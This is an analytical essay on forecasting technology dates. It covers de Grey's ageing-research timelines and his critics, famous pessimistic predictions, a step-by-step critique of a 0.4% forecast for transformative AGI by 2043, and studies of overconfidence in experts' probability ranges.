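In the same issue de Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, compared his critics to Lord Kelvin, who had dismissed flying machines, and accused them of judging an engineering project as if it were science. He wrote that nobody criticised Henry Ford on the grounds that the separate parts of a car don't move when someone pours petrol on them. He thought the SENS treatments would also have to work together, so testing one at a time for its effect on lifespan proved little. He also complained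 that the signatories didn't know the experimental work behind his proposals. He said none of them had attended his recent conference, while many of the equally eminent scientists who had refused to sign had. He argued that a forecaster who doesn't know how much work is already finished will be too pessimistic.

The car comparison fairly answers the objection about single treatments, but it weakens de Grey's case for a date. Ford could test an engine before he had a chassis. But if scientists can learn almost nothing from partial versions of SENS about how well the whole will work, they also can't use them to judge how fast they are approaching it. De Grey could still count how many of the seven therapies researchers had got working separately, but the combination might fail for reasons those tests wouldn't reveal.

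His complaint about ignorance is somewhat fair against scientists who dismissed the programme without reading the work he cited, but it doesn't show that his timetable was right. Although knowing the published experiments helps a forecaster judge how much progress the field has made, the amount of work remaining depends on problems that nobody had yet encountered.

### The *Technology Review* challenge

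In 2005 *MIT Technology Review* tried to settle the argument by offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Half the money came from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had founded. The magazine received five entries, three of which met the terms. The judges included the geneticist Craig Venter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer.

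MIT Technology Review's *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* reported the judges' verdict in 2006 that no entry had disproved SENS, but de Grey had not convincingly defended it either. Myhrvold, writing for the judges, placed it in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" and added that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims turned out to be correct. The magazine still paid $10,000 to the biologist Preston Estep and his colleagues for the best entry. A director of the Methuselah Foundation objected to the payment, telling Live Science that the challengers had simply lost (*One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*).

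Estep's team rejected the verdict in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, complaining that the panel contained no experts on ageing. They had argued that SENS was pseudoscience and that de Grey misrepresented published results. They said they had not tried to show that SENS was demonstrably wrong, because that is extremely hard to do with an untested plan. One of their examples of misrepresentation concerned epimutations, which are changes in how cells switch genes on and off. De Grey had cited a study as suggesting that these accumulate more slowly with age, but Estep's team said the study's figures for normal mice showed them increasing at every age. This mattered because de Grey's list of seven categories is complete only if, as he claimed, such changes contribute little to ageing apart from cancer.

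The contest's terms made it nearly impossible for critics to win and required very little of de Grey. A plan can deserve debate and still have a small chance of working by 2030. The judges did not estimate the probability of success or how long it would take, so surviving the challenge gave no support to his dates. Some critics overreached as well. In another eligible entry, critics called it highly likely that ageing has no solution, because any treatment drastic enough to work would tend to do more harm than good. That is a reason to expect side effects, but it could not justify "highly likely" when the treatments were mostly untested. They also saw no reason to expect technology to succeed quickly where evolution had failed. But natural selection acts only weakly on traits that appear after most animals have died or stopped breeding, so evolution's failure is weak evidence about what medicine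 could do.

### What has happened in ageing research since

Opinion has moved towards de Grey on whether the goal is possible. In 2004, by his account, the geneticist David Sinclair and other leading researchers thought medicine could extend human lifespan only modestly, perhaps by 30%. In April 2026 Sinclair watched a doctor give the first injection in a trial that he hopes will be a step towards reversing ageing altogether. The treatment, ER-100, switches on three genes normally active in embryos to return cells to a younger state. According to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), the trial will treat one eye disease in twelve patients, may last up to five years, and tests only whether the treatment is safe. The trial shows that a serious scientist now considers the goal worth pursuing, but not yet that the treatment works in people.

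De Grey's plan has a more mixed record. Clearing senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release inflammatory signals, was part of SENS from early on. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025) lists it among the methods that extend life in animals, so the critics' remark that no SENS treatment had ever done so is out of date. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) discusses SENS as one of two prominent frameworks in the field, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it commands "no respect at all".

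But researchers are also following routes that the original plan left out or rejected. ER-100 aims to undo changes in how cells read their genes. If that slows ageing generally, it will suggest that Estep's team was right to say the list of seven was incomplete. De Grey has also changed course. His 2005 plan for preventing cancer involved deleting the genes for telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens the ends of chromosomes, from cells throughout the body, but his recent mouse study used gene therapy to give the animals telomerase.

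Starting in middle age, that study combined four treatments: a transplant of young stem cells, the drug rapamycin, the telomerase therapy and a drug that removes senescent cells. De Grey said in the True Life Podcast episode *Dr. Aubrey de Grey* that the combination extended life more than any one treatment alone, but that the effect "wasn't earth-shattering". He has not announced the trebling of remaining lifespan that his milestone calls for. He hopes to test eight treatments in 2,000 mice next, once he has raised about $6 million.

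The ten-year forecast for mice depended on "adequate and focused" funding, and de Grey can fairly say that he never got it. Ageing research as a whole has had plenty of money. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, and Gems, Okholm and Lemoine (2024), in *Inflated expectations*, reported that a Saudi foundation planned to provide around $1 billion a year. Because the forecast required "focused" funding, money spent on other approaches doesn't count against it, but the date also remains untested, so de Grey can't cite it as support.

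His later dates for people have been steadier than those of 2004. In 2011, as The Week's *Is it possible to live to 1,000?* reported, he gave a 50% chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, or by about 2036. An even chance is a much more modest claim than most of his early publicity suggested. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024) describes a forecast of 12 to 15 years, or 2036 to 2039, for the first treatments that add a few decades of healthy life. The two milestones are not identical, but the date has slipped by at most about three years in thirteen, whereas it would have slipped by thirteen if he had kept saying "25 years".

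The specialists' objection to the date still stands. Gems and colleagues call the rush to develop treatments premature because scientists remain confused about the basic biology of ageing. De Grey's own book makes a similar argument. He wrote that for centuries inventors probably believed, wrongly, that powered flight was at most a few decades away, but that progress was smooth after the Wright brothers. He concluded that "bigger advances are harder to estimate the difficulty of". By that reasoning, the first real rejuvenation treatment, on which his timetable depends, is the hardest step to put a date on.

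Fight Aging! expects that researchers would need at least ten to twenty years to learn how a combination of treatments affects human lifespan. Even if treatments arrived on schedule between 2036 and 2039, their results might not be clear until some time between 2046 and 2059. Scientists are looking for a quicker test. *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives* (Afshar, 2026) describes a study of male mice that received one of four life-extending drugs or a restricted diet. After eight months, the treated mice had different chemical profiles from untreated ones, before any difference in survival had appeared. A similar signal in people could shorten trials by years, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

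## The case that cautious experts are overconfident too

Nobody can be sure that a technology will take a long time to develop if the steps required are unknown. De Grey's critics had good reason to call his dates unsupported, but those who dismissed the idea of success within a lifetime were also making a forecast about timing, which needed as much evidence as a prediction of success within a decade.

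A specialist who is 95% sure that a machine will not exist within thirty years is giving it, on average, about a 1 in 600 chance of being built each year. To justify that, the specialist needs to know of an obstacle that will last for decades and have some reason to think that nobody will get round it. Not knowing how to build the machine isn't enough. Specialists who decline to forecast, as the National Research Council committee did on molecular manufacturing, don't need such evidence.

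### Failures of nerve and of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways in which experts wrongly dismiss a technology. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. A listener can catch a failure of nerve by checking the expert's reasoning, but a failure of imagination is harder to catch because the reasoning may be sound.

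In *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, described computer scientists who agreed with him that the future is very hard to predict, then stated confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. He thought such people look closely at a problem, see no solution, and treat their own ignorance as evidence that the problem is extremely hard. Denying that a technology is near also feels like ordinary scientific doubt, although the denial can be as bold as the claim it rejects. In his view, someone who knows little should widen the range of dates in both directions.

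Muehlhauser at first called these scientists overconfident, but he withdrew that because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out. He still called them inconsistent, which is a fair criticism of people whose only evidence is their ignorance. But someone can have little idea when something will happen and still know that it can't happen soon. One reader of his essay gave the example of travel at nearly the speed of light, since engineers understand every practical means of propulsion well enough to know that all of them fall far short.

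### Rutherford, Newcomb and Wright

Lists of experts who wrongly dismissed a technology usually include the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to the next day's report in *The Times*, he was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit its target could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process used more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method but wrong to dismiss all others.

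The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London, and by his own later account it annoyed him. He soon thought of a way round the difficulty. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave out two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934, though he didn't know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the speech. (Muehlhauser's essay gives the gap as 18 years, which is the time until a reactor first generated electricity.)

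Clarke counted Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as a failure of imagination, since nobody in 1933 knew that uranium could split. But physicists already knew about neutrons, and that was enough for Szilard to see that a chain reaction might be possible. Experts therefore had no good reason to put the probability near zero, though Szilard had no basis for predicting a date either.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He thought the twentieth century might well discover forces that would carry people between continents faster than birds, although people often quote him as saying that flight was impossible. He doubted that anyone could build a successful machine from steel, cloth and wire, driven by electricity or steam. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a small petrol engine. Clarke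 called this a failure of nerve, and it is the clearest of the three cases because Newcomb was judging what engineers could do with the means they already had.

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". He made the remark privately after a disappointing season of glider tests, so it may have been discouragement more than a considered forecast. Still, it shows that knowing a problem better than almost anyone else doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how long it will take to solve.

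### Solar power and a vaccine

Muehlhauser borrows a distinction between technologies that need an insight and those that need only "grind" (steady work by many engineers). Insights are harder to predict, but specialists have also been much too pessimistic about grind, including in two recent cases where they gave numerical forecasts.

In its *World Energy Outlook* for 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that total in early 2015 and had more than 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Greenpeace, which campaigns for solar power, published two scenarios in 2010, with roughly 335 and 440 gigawatts by 2020. The actual total for 2020 was over 700 gigawatts, so Greenpeace's scenarios were also too low, though much closer than the IEA's projection.

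The IEA can reply that its figures assumed governments' stated policies and were not forecasts. That would excuse one or two misses, but later editions kept projecting almost flat yearly sales while sales kept rising. A forecaster who extended the fall in panel prices would have had reason to expect faster growth. Greenpeace wasn't a reliable guide to energy in general, though. The same scenarios projected that by 2020 the world would have more than 100 gigawatts of power stations that use mirrors to concentrate sunlight, and it had built about seven.

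The second case is the COVID-19 vaccine. In June 2020 researchers at McGill University and elsewhere surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, most of whom thought the general public was unlikely to get a vaccine before the autumn of 2021. Britain authorised one on 2 December 2020 and the United States followed nine days later. Because the specialists were forecasting general availability, the fair comparison is with April 2021, when every American adult became eligible, about half a year ahead of the forecast. The specialists had already allowed for unusual speed, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years.

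Ari Allyn-Feuer, who was working on AI at the drug company GSK, was more optimistic that month. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, he wrote that two new kinds of vaccine would probably prove highly effective and be in large-scale use in late 2020. Three years later he defended one of the most confident negative forecasts about AI.

### The denials that nobody remembers

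None of these cases shows how often specialists are too pessimistic, because people picked cases where the specialists were wrong. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay asked how he could call anyone overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true, which hardly anybody collects. In 2013 Allyn-Feuer wrote that the original design for the Hyperloop, a proposed system of high-speed travel through tubes, wouldn't work, and the companies that tried it later abandoned its main elements. Clarke's own book has a table of expected inventions, and a sceptic in 1962 would have been right to doubt that all the ones Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list as still missing in 2020 would exist by then, including nuclear rockets, fusion power, weather control and colonies on other planets.

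Most proposed technologies don't arrive in any given decade, so a low probability is often correct. Suppose inventors propose a hundred technologies and five arrive within ten years. A specialist who gave each a 5% chance was perfectly calibrated, even though a critic could list five technologies that the specialist had called unlikely and that arrived anyway. A specialist who gave each a 1% chance was overconfident, because if 1% had been right and the technologies were independent, five or more would arrive only about one time in 300.

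A critic's page of failed predictions would look the same whether the specialists were well calibrated or overconfident. Distinguishing the two requires all hundred predictions and the probability given for each, and the famous sceptics gave no probabilities. Muehlhauser recommends that forecasters record their negative predictions as well as their positive ones, which would eventually supply such a list. The base-rate argument also supports only a 5% estimate, not a claim of "never", and Smalley's answer about assemblers was much stronger than 5%.

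### A forecast of 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, a researcher at OpenAI, did give numbers, in their entry to an Open Philanthropy contest on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", took human cost to mean $25 an hour, and required the machines to be at work on a large scale by the deadline.

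Transformative AGI is a very demanding milestone. AI as clever as a person would not count if it were too expensive, or if there weren't enough robots for it to control. Sanders later commented that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI by then, and guessed that the chance of transformative AGI by 2053 was about 3%.

They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

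| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not cause a fatal delay | 70% | 0.74% |
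| Early AGI does not cause or advise such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

The second step concerns how fast an AI can learn. People take twenty or thirty years to learn a skilled job, largely by trial and error. An AI chef that improves a soufflé recipe after each attempt can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human chef. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the necessary hardware to arrive only shortly before 2043, which would leave too little time for training at human speed.

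The lowest figure, 16%, matters most. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure. At 2023 prices, that much computing would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so costs had to fall about 100,000-fold. They gave a 50% chance that cheaper chips would provide a tenfold improvement, a 40% chance of a hundredfold one and an 8% chance of more than that. The rest of the saving had to come from AI needing less computing than a brain. They said they didn't know how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing to 100,000 times as much.

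The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour, which count as successes, add up to 16%. Including several that cost almost exactly $25 would raise the total to about 25%. The even spread makes success unlikely because it gives half the probability to AI that needs more computing than a brain, and only the lowest levels lead to success. It has this effect even though it looks like a modest admission of ignorance and extends in both directions, as Muehlhauser recommends.

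The 46% for chips and power comes from a similar method. The estimate uses seven equally likely levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, each with a matching number of power stations. It gives industry a 98% chance of meeting each of the two lowest levels, then 86%, 34% and 3% for the next three, and almost no chance for the two highest. The average is 46%.

### The objection to multiplying steps

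The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already criticised this kind of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win.

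Yudkowsky accepted that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. But he thought Silver had failed to imagine how different the world would look if Trump passed the early stages, since a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than anyone had believed. People also overlook other routes to the outcome, and they avoid high probabilities for fear of sounding overconfident. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by adding enough stages. To reach the contest judges' top figure of 45% with ten steps, each step would need a probability of about 92% on average, and few people would assign ten probabilities that high when forecasting a technology that hasn't been invented.

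Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, leading forecasters in a large forecasting project used the method all the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the objection and discussed Silver's mistake. They said they had chosen steps general enough to cover many routes, and had raised their estimates for chips and power because a world close to AGI would build them faster. To test the framework, they also applied it to 2100, which would leave time to train AI slowly and recover from a war, and got 41%.

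The test shows that the method can produce a high number, but it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 are right. The last five steps, for example, are doubtful. If companies have built enough cheap AI, robots, chips and power stations by 2043, then no war or pandemic has delayed them past that date, and the chance of avoiding a fatal delay is close to 100%. Multiplying by the last five figures makes sense only if the first five assume a world without such shocks. Otherwise the answer is the product of the first five, 1.1%.

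The steps may also depend on each other more than the estimates allow. Christiano, another AI researcher, thinks that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI. If AI could do that research, better algorithms, cheaper computing and better robots would all become more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and expected a gradual effect. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the eighteenth century. They also argued that a lack of money limits chip research more than a lack of clever people does. Those are reasons to doubt a sudden leap, but the 0.4% is so low that even a modest chance of one would change it a lot. A 5% chance of a leap that made transformative AGI 50% likely by 2043 would contribute 2.5 percentage points.

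They also argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it sounds. They listed 22 possible futures, only two of which contained transformative AGI, so treating all 22 as equally likely would give it a 9% chance. But they admitted that a list with the proportions reversed would give 91%. Counting scenarios therefore can't settle what a neutral estimate would be.

### The steps as they look in late 2026

The first step now looks much more than 60% likely. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that something fundamental was missing from AI algorithms, citing unreliable chatbots, robots that walked badly and a simulated worm that still couldn't crawl. AI has since become very good at well-defined intellectual work, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that still struggle with complex real-world tasks, including managing an actual café and shop in trials.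 Transformative AGI would have to do nearly all such jobs.

The learning step has also improved. AI companies now train models by trial and error on many tasks at once, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had listed as one possible way around slow learning. This training works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and mathematics, and helps less where the result takes weeks to appear or depends on handling physical objects.

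The estimate of running costs now looks the least accurate. AI that does expert work in mathematics and programming costs far less than $250,000 an hour, which suggests that much of this work needs far less computing than their estimate for a whole brain. Dropping the five levels at which AI needs more computing than a brain would raise the 16% to about 31%, and also counting the combinations that cost almost exactly $25 would raise it to about 51%. Jobs that AI can't yet do may need more computing, so these revised figures could be too high.

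Chip production has grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They called growth of 50% a year in data-centre sales at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, a "blistering rate". At that rate, sales would have roughly tripled between early 2023 and the autumn of 2025. Instead they rose nearly thirteenfold, from about $4 billion a quarter to about $51 billion. Part of the increase came from higher prices, however, and power stations still take years to build. Robot production is also still nowhere near the 40 million a year that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated the world might need.

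The total rises from 0.4% to about 5% if the figures become 90% for algorithms, 70% for learning, 50% for running costs and 70% for chips and power, and the other six stay the same. Also leaving out the last five steps, for the reason given above, raises it to about 13%. The new figures are guesses, and stricter regulation could lower them. But modest changes to four of the ten figures multiply the forecast by twelve, so 0.4% was far more precise than the evidence allowed.

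## How far stated confidence can be trusted

Phoenix had "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. All three claimed more certainty than their evidence allowed. Psychologists have studied such overconfidence since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to give ranges for numbers that can be looked up. Other researchers have checked the ranges that physicists, finance executives and political experts give in their own fields.

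### Ranges around facts

Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* describes experiments they ran in the late 1960s, mostly on Harvard business students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. Students gave five numbers for each unknown quantity, such as the share of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. The middle number was a best estimate, with the truth equally likely to be above or below it. The next two bounded a range with a 50% chance of containing the truth, and the outer two bounded a range that should almost always contain it. Four groups got different instructions for the outer two. Lichtenstein and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 1976 and updated the review in 1982, reported the results.

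| Outer limits the students gave | How often the truth should fall outside | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of a lower value and a 1% chance of a higher one | 2% | 46% |
| A 0.1% chance of each | 0.2% | 40% |
| The "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | Not specified | 38% |

The wording made little difference. The second group's ranges missed the true value almost as often as the first group's, when they should have missed it a tenth as often. The third group gave ranges for what was possible, and the true value fell outside them nearly half the time.

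The students also had trouble with the middle of the range. In two later groups, the ranges that should have held half the true values held a third of them. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle numbers and read the outer limits off it. These limits missed just as often, so the students did not only struggle to imagine extreme values.

Two of the follow-up studies in the review are especially discouraging, because people were overconfident even when they were urged to check their ranges or were shown past data. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle range really had a 50% chance of containing the truth. Most of those who changed their range after checking made it narrower, and only 25% of the true values fell inside. Brown gave 31 people a long run of past data with each question, such as eight years of quarterly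 consumer prices with a question about prices in December 1970. The truth fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the truth.

Later experiments found much the same. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

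McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether expertise helps. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject but not the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. If the same is true of technology dates, a specialist's central date deserves more weight than an outsider's, but the specialist's 90% range is no more likely to contain the answer.

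### Physicists' error bars

Quiz questions are an artificial test, and people who give ranges as part of their work might do better. Physicists publish an uncertainty with almost every measurement, and later, more precise measurements show whether it was large enough. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published 1986) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. He had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, and fifteen years later his result turned out to be 0.6% off, three times his standard error. An error that large should happen about once in 370 measurements.

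Henrion and Fischhoff examined 306 estimates of particle properties and found that the better value fell outside the 98% range 7% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, that share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Physicists are much better calibrated than Harvard's students were, but they still miss several times too often. They can also agree on a wrong value, as when measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on one that was 17 kilometres a second too low.

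In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) made a much larger comparison, covering 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty. If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, the gap would exceed twice the uncertainty in 4.6% of pairs. The actual share was 16% in nuclear and particle physics, 18% in medicine and 35% in studies where many laboratories measured the same sample. Gaps of more than five times the uncertainty should occur about once in 1.7 million pairs, but they made up 2% of pairs in medicine and 12% in the laboratory comparisons.

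Many of these large errors come from causes nobody thought of. Physicists at the Large Electron Positron collider didn't know for its first five years that current leaking from a nearby electric railway was changing their magnets' field and affecting a key measurement. Technology forecasters face the same difficulty with steps nobody has discovered yet, and they can't repeat a measurement with better equipment.

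### Finance executives' 80% ranges

The best evidence on professional forecasts comes from Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, they asked senior American finance executives what the S&P 500 share index would return over the next year. Each executive gave a best estimate, a low figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range.

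Across 13,346 forecasts, the actual market return fell inside the executives' ranges 36.3% of the time. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns since 1950 covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range as wide as the historical one. They missed low and high about equally often, so they were not simply too optimistic about the market. Even in a calm period from 2003 to 2006, their ranges contained the actual return only 59% of the time.

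Ten years of surveys contain only about ten independent outcomes, because all the executives in one survey were forecasting the same return and one-year returns that start three months apart overlap. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error at about 8 percentage points after allowing for this, and 36% is still far below 80%. They also checked whether the executives were just bad with numbers by asking how many years a dollar that doubles every year takes to reach a million. Executives whose answers were further from the correct one (20 years) did not give noticeably narrower ranges.

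### Political experts on the certain and the impossible

Advocates and sceptics of a technology often say that something is bound to happen or never will, without giving a range. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) has the best-known evidence on such claims. Over about two decades, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. About 15% of the events they gave no chance of happening did happen, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not happen.

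Those rates don't apply directly to technology. Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something, so each was fairly likely to begin with. A factory that assembles objects atom by atom is a less likely outcome, so someone who calls it impossible before 2035 may well be wrong less than 15% of the time. But a forecaster who says "never" is claiming to be wrong hardly ever, and Tetlock's experts were wrong much more often than that.

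In 2023 Tetlock and three colleagues published results for forecasts that looked much further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chance that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell faster with time. Specialist knowledge can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some questions. But Tetlock and his colleagues had chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and new technologies often change fast.

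### Who does better

Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, forecasters gave 75% ranges for the next day's highest temperature. The actual temperature fell outside those ranges 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other, close to the expected 25%. Most of Alpert and Raiffa's students missed more often than that, even with ranges meant to be nearly certain.

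These forecasters had given probabilities every day for years and learned the result within a day. But working as a weather forecaster does not guarantee good calibration. In another weather study, Staël von Holstein asked 28 participants for probabilities of average temperatures up to five days ahead and of total rainfall over five days. By the reviewers' estimate, about 30% of the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have contained 98% of them.

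Training helps too. After ten questions, Alpert and Raiffa showed some groups their results and told them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning move their outer limits further apart. On the next ten questions, two groups cut their misses on 98% ranges from 39% to 23%, and another group from 21% to 9%. In a study by Schaefer and Borcherding, 22 students who got detailed feedback after each of four sessions cut their misses from 39% to 12%. All of these groups still missed several times more often than the 2% expected for a 98% range.

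Calibration training on one task doesn't always improve calibration on another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that trained people did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. About a third of their subjects had used probabilities well on some tasks before training. An advocate who has practised on trivia questions may therefore be a little more reliable about dates, or no more reliable at all.

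### How much of the overconfidence is real

The way researchers measure overconfidence can exaggerate it. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that random error in people's answers is enough to make them look overconfident. Suppose someone privately gives an 80% chance to each of 300 claims, and 80% of them come true. When asked, this person says 70%, 80% or 90% at random, a hundred times each. If 80% of the claims in each group come true, the person looks overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 70%. A researcher who studies only the most confident claims will see only the overconfidence. Reporters and readers have the same problem with technology dates, because they mostly hear the most confident ones.

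Random variation in the width of ranges can also make them contain the truth less often. Suppose someone's 80% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. On a bell curve, the narrow ones contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of 71%. Such variation could explain a fall from 80% to about 71%, but not to the 36% that Ben-David and colleagues found. Soll and Klayman concluded that variation contributed, but that the main problem was that people's ranges were too narrow.

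How well calibrated people look also depends on the questions. On questions with two possible answers, people tend to be overconfident when the questions are hard and underconfident when they are easy. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that nobody can look well calibrated on a test with many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Difficulty may also matter when people give ranges, though there is less evidence for this. In one study by Pitz, people gave ranges that should have contained the truth a third of the time. The ranges contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of famous buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, the subject they knew best and the only one on which they were underconfident. Predicting the date of a technology that hasn't been invented is surely closer to the hard questions than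 the easy ones.

People's ranges also depend on how researchers ask for them. Mandelkern and a co-author, who are sceptical of the usual reading of this research, cite a study that asked for 80% ranges in two ways. When people gave the whole range at once, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, the range contained the true value 57% of the time. Both questions should produce the same range, so the 39% figure can't reflect only what people believe.

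Other formats do better still. *How To Survey Confidence* describes a method in which experts give a realistic low figure, a realistic high figure and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high figures. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time.

Some people may also choose narrow ranges on purpose. A range of 2030 to 2200 is very likely to be right but almost useless to anyone planning a career, so a speaker who wants to be helpful might offer 2030 to 2040 and accept being wrong more often. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster made this argument about everyday estimates in the 1990s. The argument is a reasonable defence of the speaker, but it doesn't help a listener who takes a stated "90%" literally.

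Better questions remove much of the gap between 39% and 80%, so studies that use the crudest format shouldn't be taken as a measure of how irrational people are. But even the best of these formats left experts overconfident by about 12 percentage points, and advocates who announce a date in an interview usually don't have the help of such a format.

### From quizzes to technology dates

Technology forecasters get almost none of the quick, frequent feedback that weather forecasters get. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed mathematical results showing that a perfectly consistent reasoner should always expect to be calibrated if they learn how every earlier event turned out before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, the reasoner should expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent. The events that technology forecasters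 predict seldom are.

Feedback isn't always enough, though. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an expert who predicted cinema audiences for 175 films or double bills over more than a year and learned each result. The expert's calibration improved only in the first few days, and ranges that should have contained the result half the time contained it 37% of the time. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues followed individual finance executives over twelve years. Executives whose range had missed gave a wider one next time, but their ranges remained far too narrow. If people learn this slowly from yearly results, someone who waits ten years for each result will hardly learn at all.

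Evidence is mixed on whether stated ranges become less reliable over longer horizons. In a simulated factory exercise by Pickhardt and Wallace, students' 98% ranges missed 7% of the time for events one "day" ahead, 24% for two days and 32% for three. But the finance executives did better over ten years than over one. Their ranges for the average yearly return over a decade were about three-quarters as wide as past returns suggested they should be, compared with about a third for a single year. Good and bad years partly cancel out in a ten-year average, though, and predicting the date of a single invention involves no such averaging.

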